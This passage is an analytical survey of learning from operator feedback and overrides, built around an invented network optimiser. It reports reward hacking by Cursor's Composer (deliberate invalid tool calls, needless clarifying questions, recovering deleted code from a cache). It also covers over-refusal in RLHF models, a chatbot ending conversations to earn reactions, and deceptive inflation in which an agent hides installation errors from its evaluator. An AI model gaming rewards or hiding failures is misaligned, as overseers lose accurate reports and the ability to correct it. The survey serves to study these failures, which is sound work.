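So "good" often means "better than what you usually do". Reinforcement learning already has a quantity like this, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the system can expect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. V(s) is what it can expect if it simply acts as usual. As an action becomes a habit, its advantage falls to zero, so a trainer whose praise tracks the advantage will gradually stop praising. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, therefore uses the feedback f in place of the advantage and adjusts the policy's parameters θ directly:

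change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of the action the system took, and α is a step size. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing.

They compared the two methods on a small wheeled robot, which learned from a camera to follow a ball, back away from it, or travel between a ball and a cylinder. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones and failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts.

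A robot trained with TAMER failed because of how the algorithm interprets praise. The trainer taught it to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid presses of "good", and to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. Shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer pressed "good" once, it drove off. One press was weaker praise than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted rating for staying still below the rating for driving forward. COACH does not have this problem, because any praise strengthens the action. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm would respond, which most operators would not.

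COACH can also behave suboptimally when feedback tracks the advantage, as Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. MacGlashan and colleagues had argued that with such feedback it converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. Shah, Halpern and colleagues found the same problem when people give feedback as a reward or as a statement of the right policy. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three kinds of feedback.

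### Praise compared within five seconds

If a rater's standards drift slowly, two ratings given a few seconds apart should still be comparable. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) builds on this idea, reusing data from 50 people who had each rated a program's play on a continuous scale from negative to positive while it learned three games. Each person rated a bowling game for 5 minutes, and a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek for 10 minutes each. Nearly identical behaviour often got very different ratings at different times, especially in the two games rated for longer.

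Ji and Chen turn the ratings into comparisons. They compare every pair in a five-second window of ten consecutive ratings, which yields 45 comparisons. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. They then fit a Bradley–Terry reward model for each person, and the program keeps training with that model's scores after the person has left.

With the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, this method beat a reward model fitted directly to the ratings in all three games. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than direct fitting in the treasure hunt, presumably because turning careless ratings into comparisons does not correct them. Averaging the votes of all 50 people's models did best in every game, and in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek it also beat rewards that experts had designed by hand.

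A network has far fewer than 50 operators to average over. Each comparison also spans at most five seconds, which is long enough to judge whether a game character is exploring or stuck, but far too short to judge the effects of pulling link 12.

### What does an override mean?

An operator who overrides an action shows the system what they would have done instead. This is more informative than a rating, but the system still needs an assumption about how broadly the correction applies.

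Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, assume that a person's correction still applies a short way into the future. In their main experiment, a person supervised a simulated car in heavy traffic. Once a second, the program predicted where the car would go if it kept repeating its current action, and drew the path on the screen. If the path led to a crash, the person took the controls. The method treated the same correction as the person's preference at each of the next L predicted positions, so one takeover produced several comparisons.

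After 10,000 steps of training, which took 12 minutes, the car completed 76% of its test drives. The best alternative method completed 46%, and a human driver completed 95%. During training, the person had controlled the car for 2,900 steps, compared with 4,900 for the alternative method.

The choice of L is a compromise, which Cai and colleagues express as a bound on how much worse the car's policy is than the person's:

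gap = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

Here ε is the error left over from training, δ_pref measures how far the copied corrections differ from what the person would have done, and δ_dist measures how far the labelled situations differ from those the car meets. A larger L covers more situations but makes the copied corrections less accurate. An L of four steps, or 0.4 seconds, worked best. The method assumes that the person always knows the best correction. Cai and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

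How long a correction stays valid depends on the reason for it. An operator who refuses to pull link 12 at 14:10 would almost certainly refuse at 14:11 and probably at 17:00. But after midnight they want the link pulled, so a learner that applied the refusal for twelve hours would end up doing the opposite of what they want.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deployable Vision-driven UAV River Navigation via Human-in-the-loop Preference Alignment*, make a more modest assumption. Their method, SPAR-H, takes an override to mean only that the person's action is better in that state than the one the system proposed. It uses this comparison to adjust the policy directly at the state where the person intervened, and to train a reward model that scores the steps where nobody did. Reinforcement learning on those scores then improves the rest of the policy, so a correction spreads to situations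 that the model treats as similar.

The researchers tested the method on a drone that follows rivers by camera. Over five simulated flights, a person overrode 144 of 846 actions (17%). The policy trained on these overrides earned the highest average reward of the seven methods compared and varied least between starting points. But the researchers had collected the overrides from the same five starting points, so the test shows little about new stretches of river.

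They then flew a real drone along about 1.7 kilometres of the Wabash River in Indiana, in five flights totalling 377 steps, and retrained it every ten steps. On the early flights, the drone turned on the spot near a bridge because of errors in recognising water, and the person had to intervene often. By the fifth flight, it passed a highway without help despite similar errors. Wang, Li and colleagues report how often the person intervened but not a success rate, and they flew no comparison flights without learning. Some of the drop in interventions could therefore be due to easier stretches of river or to the person growing used to the drone.

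The overseer intervened for two reasons, danger and obvious inefficiency, but SPAR-H records both the same way. The distinction would matter to network operators, who might tolerate a slow repair but not an outage.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, also treat an override as a comparison, but they let its influence vary with the state. Their robot arm learns both from a reward for completing its task and from a person who can take over. An override pulls the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one. The pull is strong where the person's action has a higher estimated future reward than the policy's current action, and it weakens as that gap narrows.

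After training, the arm worked without help. It pressed a bell from above in 100% of trials, pushed a ball to its target in 70%, and moved a sandbag in 68%. The best competing methods succeeded in 100%, 46% and 66%, so only the ball task showed a clear gain. Mo and colleagues give no totals for how often people intervened, but their plots show interventions becoming rarer as training went on.

They also tested crude corrections. For the sandbag, people moved the arm to a generally safe area instead of putting it back on course. Success fell from 68% to 52%, and from 66% to 30% for a rival method that partly imitates the person's actions. This supports treating an override as better than what the arm was doing, rather than as the exact action to copy, at least when the person is mainly trying to prevent damage.

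However, the method checks the person's judgment against the task reward, which makes sense only if the reward is right. The arm's reward was simple and correct, since the bell either rang or did not. In the network, the corresponding reward would be repair speed, and waiting until midnight always scores worse on speed. The method would therefore give the least weight to the overrides that operators most need it to learn from.

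None of these methods records why the person intervened. In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues point out that the same turn of a steering wheel could mean "avoid the cones", "change lanes" or "stay near the puddles". Their method lets people speak while steering. A language model works out which features of the situation the words refer to and how much the importance of those features should change. A statistical rule then combines the model's output with the physical correction, relying more on the words when they are specific.

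Fifteen non-expert users tried the system in a driving simulator. The learned preferences had an average error of 0.46 when people used both words and steering, compared with 0.58 for steering alone and 0.57 for words alone. Users found the combination easier to understand than steering alone, though not significantly easier to use. When one user told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it, the system avoided learning the wrong preference, which it would have learned from steering alone.

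Recording and interpreting the words of each correction took about three to six seconds. That is slow for a driver, but an operator who has just refused to pull link 12 has time to add "not before midnight".

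## Can a deployed system keep adapting to its operators?

An operator who refuses to pull link 12 on Tuesday afternoon should not have to refuse again on Wednesday. If the optimiser learns from the refusal, the night shift benefits too. If the network changes, or the operators start to want something different, new feedback can replace outdated feedback. Continual adaptation is the last step in the five-step argument, so it has to catch whatever errors the earlier steps leave.

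An early version of this idea ran on a weekly cycle. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and believed the cause was a shortage of labels on very good answers. So they trained the best language model they could, paid crowdworkers to compare its answers, and trained a new reward model and a new policy on the old and new comparisons together. Then they repeated the process. This addresses the problem Christiano and colleagues had in Pong, because crowdworkers keep comparing the policy's latest answers as it improves.

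To test whether the fresh labels caused the improvement, they trained two models on equally large sets of about 44,000 comparisons. One set covered only answers from early models. The other drew a third of its comparisons from early models, a third from an intermediate stage and a third from the weekly updated models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. But their choices became harder to predict as the answers improved. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices between early answers, but only 67% of those between the newest ones.

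More labels of the same kind could not correct one error, the models' tendency to simply refuse dangerous requests. To train for harmlessness, Bai and colleagues had asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and then pick the more harmful of two answers. The models tended to refuse because these comparisons showed what to avoid, but not what a thoughtful reply would look like. The researchers partly compensated by training on more prompts about helpfulness. For a fuller solution, they planned to ask crowdworkers to pick the best answer instead.

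### A network optimiser that learns from overrides

Network operators give feedback in the middle of other work, unlike crowdworkers, who are paid to compare answers. Gaikwad and Doke designed NPO (Network Performance Optimizer) for operators who decide whether to remove a faulty component or leave it running.

For each scenario, meaning a type of situation with its traffic, layout and recent faults, NPO stores a score R between 0 and 1 for its confidence in the action it would recommend. If R is above a threshold and the action complies with a fixed set of safety rules, NPO shows the recommendation to an operator. NPO then converts the operator's response into a number, y, and learns from it. The response also determines the "alignment loss", the measure of misalignment that NPO tries to reduce.

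| Operator's response | Label y | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Skipped | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Override | 0 | 1 |

Oddly, NPO counts a skipped recommendation as a smaller loss than a neutral response, yet a skip lowers the score more. The definition of a like matters more. NPO records one whenever an operator "accepts or explicitly endorses" a recommendation, so an operator who studied the capacity chart and one who just let the recommendation through would produce the same label.

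After each response, NPO moves the score part of the way towards the label:

R(new) = R + η × (y − R)

Suppose the score for removing a link like link 12 is 0.85, the threshold is 0.8 and the learning rate, η, is 0.1. One override lowers the score to 0.765, which is below the threshold, so NPO stops recommending the removal. The update affects only that scenario, so it cannot disrupt behaviour that operators already like in other scenarios, but NPO also learns nothing from it about similar ones. An override can also trigger retraining, which may extend the correction to other scenarios.

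NPO chooses the threshold with a bandit algorithm, which learns which of several options works best by trying them. The options are thresholds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and for each one the algorithm counts likes as successes and overrides as failures. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each threshold from that threshold's record and picks the threshold with the highest draw. A threshold with a short record has a wide range of plausible rates, so it still gets an occasional trial.

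This makes NPO recommend repairs less readily after overrides and more readily after likes. But a fault that NPO wrongly leaves alone produces neither a like nor an override, so the bandit has no record of repairs it should have proposed. A high threshold can look excellent because NPO then recommends repairs only in the easy cases.

The safety rules stay outside the learning loop, and NPO learns only which of the permitted actions operators want. One example rule from Gaikwad and Doke defers changes outside maintenance windows. It would have stopped the removal of link 12 on Tuesday afternoon, whatever the operators had clicked.

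A final component monitors the alignment loss and triggers retraining. Gaikwad and Doke call this monitor's reliability "meta-alignment" and measure it by how often the monitor does what an ideal supervisor would do. They argue that it needs no separate solution, because a monitor that learns from good feedback will become reliable as the recommendations do. Their proof adds little to the definition. It assumes that the ideal responses are known and that the loss falls to zero, and concludes that a monitor whose agreement with the ideal approaches 100% will match the ideal with high probability. In practice, the monitor relies on the same labels as the rest of the system, so if an operator approves a removal that later causes an outage, the monitor records a success.

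### What the score converges to

Gaikwad and Doke also claim that learning from feedback drives the alignment loss to zero. In the proof, they redefine the loss as |y − R|, the distance between the latest label and the score. They argue that the score approaches the average label and that the distance therefore goes to zero.

The first part is roughly right, but the second does not follow unless operators always give the same label. Suppose they like a recommendation 90% of the time and override it 10% of the time. The average label is 0.9. With the score at exactly 0.9, a like leaves a distance of 0.1 and an override leaves a distance of 0.9, so the expected loss is

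0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

Further learning will not reduce the average loss at that score, because the loss comes from operators contradicting each other or themselves. With the loss from the table, the average would be 0.1, and it would fall only if operators overrode the system less often.

With a fixed learning rate, which the proof allows, the score does not settle at 0.9 either. If η = 0.1, a single override takes it from 0.9 to 0.81, and the next several likes bring it back. Its long-run standard deviation is about 0.07. Engineers could stop the fluctuation by reducing η as labels accumulate, but the score would then be slow to follow a real change. For example, if the score were a plain average of all labels so far, then after 1,000 labels it would need another 1,000 to move halfway to a new average, compared with about seven when η is fixed at 0.1. The proof assumes that what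 operators want never changes, which is when continual adaptation is least useful. For a live network, a fixed η is reasonable despite some fluctuation, because it lets the score keep up with changes.

A more serious problem is that the average label may differ from what the operators want. The proof assumes that errors in the feedback average out to zero, which might be true of errors from haste or a slip of the mouse. But if operators approve removals because their screen does not show spare capacity, the errors all favour approval, and the score approaches 0.9 just as smoothly. A score of 0.9 then means that operators approve 90% of the time, which is different from a 90% chance that the removal is right.

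The simulation could not reveal this problem. Gaikwad and Doke ran the loop for hundreds of episodes with a synthetic preference model in place of an operator. This model had a true score for every scenario, and it usually issued an override when NPO's score was far from the true one and a like when the two were close. The alignment loss fell consistently when overrides triggered retraining, and stagnated when the system did not learn from feedback. The bandit settled on thresholds of about 0.7 to 0.8. Tuning the threshold for reward did not guarantee a lower alignment loss, so monitoring only one of the two could be misleading.

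These results suggest that the loop can recover a preference when the labels reveal it. But the simulated operator had a clear preference and detected every discrepancy, so the simulation assumed the second step of the argument, that operators can judge outcomes.

### Sixteen overrides in a year

Gaikwad and Doke say that operations teams also use NPO on production networks. The deployed parts include override logging, threshold tuning and safety checks, but the learning curves all come from the simulation.

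Over 12 months, operators overrode 16 recommendations, less than 1% of the total. The average repair time for incidents that degraded performance fell by 33%, and diagnosis took half as long. The safety rules rejected fewer than 0.5% of recommendations. NPO's predictions of traffic imbalances were right 92% of the time, and it predicted 88% of the imbalances that occurred.

A one-third cut in repair time is worth having for an operations team, but it is weak evidence of alignment. Repair speed is exactly the objective that the invented network's designers wrote down, and the operators complained about what that objective left out. Gaikwad and Doke used only the simulation to compare NPO with a version that learns nothing from feedback, so the learning's contribution to these real-world figures is unknown. It may well be small, since sixteen overrides come to about one every three weeks, spread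 over a system with thousands of components. NPO also draws its recommendations from playbooks that operators had already written and reviewed, which could explain much of the approval.

The low override rate is hard to interpret for another reason. If we ignore overrides given by mistake,

override rate = share of recommendations that are wrong × share of wrong ones that operators catch

Suppose NPO made 2,000 recommendations in the year. If 16 were wrong and the operators caught them all, the log would contain 16 overrides. It would also contain 16 if 160 were wrong and the operators caught only one in ten because they had stopped checking, a habit that a later section gives evidence for. In the second case, the system would learn from the 144 uncaught errors that its advice had been good.

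Rechecking the approvals would help separate the two cases. A second engineer with plenty of time to examine 100 randomly chosen approvals would expect to find no errors in the first case and about seven in the second. This check would take a few days and provide better evidence about alignment than another year of counting overrides.

Gaikwad and Doke say the monitor may reinforce bad behaviour instead of correcting it if people game the feedback, if the system misinterprets it, or if it has no proper basis in the operational context. They think it reasonable to treat supervision in large networks as trustworthy by default, or as correcting itself over time, because operators work with good instruments, NPO logs the time, operator's identity and explanation for every override, and engineers investigate failures to find the root cause.

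The last reason is the strongest. An investigation could trace Thursday's outage back to Tuesday's approval and correct the label. But investigations start from incidents. An unnecessary loss of spare capacity that causes no outage will probably never be investigated, and neither will a repair that NPO failed to recommend. The logged explanations also come with overrides, while the doubtful labels are more likely to be among the approvals. Gaikwad and Doke leave weighting feedback by its reliability to future work.

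### A coding agent retrained every five hours

NPO had 16 overrides to learn from in a year. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, gets millions of signals a day from programmers, who oversee the code its models write and are responsible for it. Most of these signals are implicit feedback, which the company infers from what programmers do in their normal work.

Cursor first used such feedback for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

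0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. NPO uses a separate algorithm to decide when to show one, but here the decision follows from the reward.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about 1% more suggestions and saw far fewer unwanted ones. This is good evidence that a live feedback loop can fit a model to users' reactions to small edits they can judge at a glance.

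Engineers still have to decide what counts as a reaction. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the same idea, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user does not press Tab within 10 seconds. This rule also counts a good suggestion as rejected when a programmer spends 11 seconds thinking about it.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues extended the method to Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code across a project, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Coding models usually train in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues used real sessions because, they point out, a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer.

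Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) from users' interactions with the current version and converts the users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version, and releases it to users if there are no significant regressions. The speed matters because the training method works best on behaviour that the current version produced. Training on feedback about older versions is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

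Composer's exact reward is secret, but Cursor has described the kind of signal it looks for. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview hosted by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the research lead Federico Cassano describes finding signs that a user was "happy or sad" with the model's output. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes two measures that Cursor uses when testing the software around its models. The first, the "Keep Rate", is the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. For the second, a language model judges from the user's replies whether they were satisfied. Moving on to the next feature is a strong sign of success, and pasting in an error report is a sign of failure.

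Cursor tested the Composer loop with an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users at the same time. Jackson and colleagues report three changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, measured among people doing real work. However, the two measures of quality moved only a little, and the post does not give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error. Both measures are also close to the signals that Cursor trains on. The test shows that the loop can improve how users react soon after an edit, but these measures do not show whether the code was better a month later.

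Learning from live feedback also limits what a system can try. In a simulation, engineers can have a model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and learn from the differences. A real user sees only one attempt, and a strange one disrupts their work. Cassano adds that the method cannot build a model from scratch, because people will not use a bad model and so will not give feedback on it. Network operators would tolerate even less experimentation. They would not let an optimiser pull link 12 in several different ways to compare their reactions.

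### Do live users expose reward hacks?

Composer learned at least two ways of gaining reward that its designers did not intend. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because the example was then discarded and it avoided the penalty.

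Suppose, for example, that success scores 1, failure scores −1, and a task has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt then scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. A broken call scores 0, which makes it the better choice even though it never solves the problem. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If they also score −1, the honest attempt becomes the better choice.

The second hack was harder to recognise because asking a clarifying question is often the right response to an ambiguous request. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The reward gave it no incentive to stop asking. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply until the team noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

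An optimiser that learns from overrides has a similar incentive. It can avoid them by recommending nothing whenever a fault is difficult, and its record would look excellent to the operators. To detect this, they would have to track how often it makes a recommendation, much as Cursor tracked edits.

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, since every stage between the user and the reward can have a flaw. But they argue that hacks are also less likely to go unnoticed. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score and nobody objects, whereas real users want their programs to work. If the reward "truly captures what users want", they write, then a higher reward means a better model by definition, and each attempted hack reveals a flaw to fix.

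This is partly right, because broken tool calls and needless questions both frustrate users, so a live system generates evidence of the problem that a simulation would lack. But the condition assumes what reward hacking puts in doubt, and the reward did not meet it in either example. The broken calls may well have annoyed users, but the training pipeline threw those examples away. Jackson and colleagues say they discovered the needless questions through their own monitoring. Live use helped engineers find a hack once they looked at something other than the reward.

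Users can also reward a hack. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test in which a deployed chatbot learned to earn "Love" reactions from users on its messages. Each of three versions answered at least a million prompts. A version trained moderately hard on the signal won 9.7% more reactions than the baseline, and the most heavily trained version won 28% more but also began to end conversations unnecessarily. That version still ranked first on users' reactions, and the researchers had to notice the behaviour themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 2025, which a later section covers, also went wrong partly because of signals of users' approval.

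*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* trained on a model's predictions of users' reactions. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues that training a video recommender directly on users' behaviour would be safer, on the grounds that behaviour reflects real preferences. In live tests, this increased time spent in the app by 0.299% and watching time by 0.610%, compared with 0.269% and 0.537% for training on a reward model. But both measures rise when the app holds people's attention, so the tests would count extra watching as a success even if some users would rather have watched less.

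Cursor later found more hacks by other means. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, the company deleted features from working programs and asked the model to rebuild them. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered part of a deleted function from a leftover cache file, and in another case decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API (an interface through which programs use outside software). AI monitoring tools helped the team find and diagnose both hacks. These tasks had no users to complain, so the examples fit the claim that simulations lack a natural check, but they also show that engineers can build a check that does not depend on complaints.

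There is little newer evidence on the five-hour loop. Neither the Composer 2.5 post nor Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, reports further results from it, though Grok 4.5 trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, including users' interactions with their code. SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor became Grok Build in November.

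### Errors that more feedback can reach

Continual adaptation handles some kinds of drift well. Suppose a new customer doubles the invented network's afternoon traffic, and operators begin to refuse removals that they used to approve. In a system like NPO with η = 0.1, two overrides in a row would lower a score from 0.9 to 0.73. With a threshold of 0.8, the unwanted recommendations would stop within days, without anyone rewriting the objective.

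Drift in the other direction is harder for the system to track. If the company later adds enough capacity to make afternoon removals safe, operators can't like them because the system has stopped recommending them. The score stays at 0.73 until the bandit happens to try a lower threshold. An engineer could have the system occasionally show operators an action it no longer recommends and collect their feedback without carrying it out.

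The loop can also correct errors that people notice while the system is still collecting their reactions, which for Composer usually means within an hour of the edit. If a user complains about a crash, the next version may be better by that evening. But a security flaw can go unnoticed in the code for months, and the edit that introduced it still counts as kept.

Waiting longer before assigning the reward would catch more of these errors. Jackson and colleagues expect this to happen as agents take on tasks that last for hours, because users will then judge a finished result instead of a single edit. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also lists better use of longer-term signals as a goal. But late feedback is rarer, and it is harder to tell which of many earlier decisions led to the result. Composer 2.5's training partly addresses this by inserting a short written hint at the point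 where the model went wrong, then training the model towards what it would have done with the hint. A person or program must locate the mistake first.

The running software also provides late information. *Bots for the last mile* (Lalkaka, September 2026) introduced a Cursor tool that follows a change into production and flags anything it makes worse, and another that searches for security flaws. Their findings could correct the label on an edit that the user had happily kept. The equivalent for the network would be to link every outage and capacity shortage to the approvals that preceded it.

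Without such outside information, extra labels may not help at all. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats feedback as a narrow channel that reduces people's values to judgments, and then those judgments to clicks or ratings. It derives a minimum error that collecting more data cannot lower.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies feedback that is biased only in certain situations. The paper's formula suggests that a learner can overcome the bias by asking enough questions, and can do so efficiently if something flags those situations. However, the calculation assumes that each label shows whether the person chose the better option, when a real label shows only which option they chose.

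In the invented network, suppose that waiting is the better plan and operators choose it 60% of the time. Suppose instead that pulling the link is better, but a misleading screen leads operators to choose it only 40% of the time. In both cases, 60% of the clicks favour waiting, so collecting more clicks would not distinguish between them. A flag on the misleading screen would help the company see where to investigate, but someone would still have to find out what happened to the network after each choice.

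## What if operators cannot see everything the system did?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot to grasp objects by having people compare video clips of its attempts. The robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. Even an honest and careful evaluator could have rewarded this behaviour, because depth was hard to judge in the original clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. They could do so only because they had noticed the problem and worked out what information the evaluators lacked.

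The network operators are in the same position if their screen shows repair times and alarms but not spare capacity. The second step of the argument for feedback, that operators can judge outcomes they could not have specified, holds only if they can see those outcomes.

### Rewarding what looks good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what training does in this situation. In their model, the system sees everything that happens, but the evaluator sees only an observation, such as a video or a log. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened, which gives a probability to each history that could lie behind the observation. They then judge the observation by its average value under that belief:

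apparent value = sum over possible histories of (belief in the history × true value of the history)

The evaluator chooses between outcomes as in the Bradley–Terry model, with apparent values as the utilities. An ordinary learner assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it assigns the apparent value to what actually happened. If each history always produces the same observation, with unlimited comparisons the learner favours the policy with the highest average apparent value. In the robot's case, people thought they saw a grasp, and the learner attributed their approval to a hand hovering in front of the object.

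The evaluators in this model are idealised, because they consider every possibility and make only the random errors that Bradley–Terry allows. Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

An evaluator can be wrong in either direction. The overestimation error of a history is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true value exceeds the apparent one, or zero. Lang and colleagues average these errors over everything a policy does and use them to define two kinds of failure, both relative to the truly best policy:

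- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy, and it looks better.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy, but its true value is worse.

"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the evaluator and does not require intent. Overjustification is less intuitive, because giving people accurate information is usually good. The paper's example is a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next. Going through the work in detail for the full hour would inform the adviser better but would be a worse use of the meeting.

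Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur under three conditions. Each history must always produce the same observation, the policy that looks best must not be truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy it is compared with must not also look best. The proof is short. For any policy,

average apparent value − average true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

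The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, so the left side is larger for the trained policy. The right side must be too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality: compared with the best policy, the trained policy must gain at least as much from evaluation error as it loses in true value.

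The theorem does not establish how often training goes wrong or how bad the failures are. Training can find the best policy even if evaluators misjudge every policy, as long as they rank the best one first. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, because skipping the reward model does not let evaluators see more of what the system did.

### An installation log with a missing error

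Lang and colleagues illustrate both failures with an agent that installs software. It first installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. Installing CUDA successfully adds 10 points, and failing subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages while installing CUDA. If the installation then fails, the agent loses 1 more point because the user dislikes hidden failures.

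The evaluator sees only the log. If it shows that the drivers were installed but contains nothing about CUDA, the agent either stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. Suppose the evaluator thinks these are equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, so the evaluator values the log at the average, −2.

Now suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time. With normal logging, the agent gets 11 points for a success and −4 for a failure, and the evaluator correctly sees an average of 3.5. If the agent hides errors, the true average falls to 3.0, but the evaluator sees an average of 4.5, because a success still looks worth 11 and a failure leaves an ambiguous log that looks worth −2. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation.

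The numbers below come from the paper's formulas. In the second case, CUDA succeeds 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a log without a CUDA message hides a failure.

| Policy | Case 1: true value | Case 1: looks like | Case 2: true value | Case 2: looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install drivers, then stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
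| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the second case the agent should stop after the drivers, but a suspicious evaluator would take the short log as evidence of a hidden failure. Training instead leads the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the failure would at least be visible. This behaviour is called overjustification. More suspicion is therefore not a general remedy, though it would help in the first case, where hiding errors stops benefiting the agent once the evaluator is more than five-sixths (83%) sure that a missing message conceals a failure.

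An evaluator who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly which policy the agent was following would not be fooled on average, because they would know how often that policy fails and could allow for it. But operators rarely know the policy of a system whose behaviour they are still trying to assess.

In the invented network, the optimiser could engage in deceptive inflation by moving traffic onto links that do not appear on the operators' screen, so that a repair seems to use no spare capacity. It could engage in overjustification by running a disruptive load test before every repair to reassure operators who would have been right to trust the plan without the test.

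### Can the learner allow for the operator's blind spots?

The standard learner goes wrong partly because it models the evaluator incorrectly. If it were given what the evaluator believed after seeing each log, it could attribute their approval to the history they thought had happened. Lang and colleagues analyse how much this would help, assuming that the beliefs are known exactly and the labels are unlimited.

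Comparisons then reveal the apparent value of every observation, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice of policy. The learner has to work backwards from these averages to the true values, which is sometimes impossible. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and its true value is 10 either way. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely. An objective that gives 0 points for success with normal logging and 20 for success with errors suppressed has the same average, so it predicts the same choices. Further comparisons between logs could not rule this objective out, and an agent that pursued it would hide errors.

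A change to the objective goes undetected only if it averages to zero under the evaluator's belief for every observation. This ambiguity is limited further because the value of a history is the sum of the values of the states it passes through, so some assignment of values to states must be able to produce the change. In the paper's notation, the ambiguity is ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**. **Γ** turns the values of states into values of histories, and **B** turns those into apparent values, so the ambiguity is everything that **Γ** can produce and **B** turns into zero.

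The second limit can remove the ambiguity completely. In another example, an agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. With default logging, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so it looks the same as skipping NumPy. But the states in a run that skips NumPy also occur in runs with unambiguous logs, so the learner can calculate the value of skipping from those runs. It can then work out the value of the silent installation from the evaluator's average.

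Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner on four versions of these examples, with a simulated evaluator. The standard learner found the wrong policy in all four. The learner that was given the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three, but in the fourth the agent still hid errors. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck because some ambiguity remained.

Nobody will know an operator's beliefs exactly, so it matters how sensitive the method is to mistakes about them. Where there is no ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that sufficiently small mistakes cause only small errors in the inferred objective:

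error in the objective ≤ ρ × size of the objective × Q

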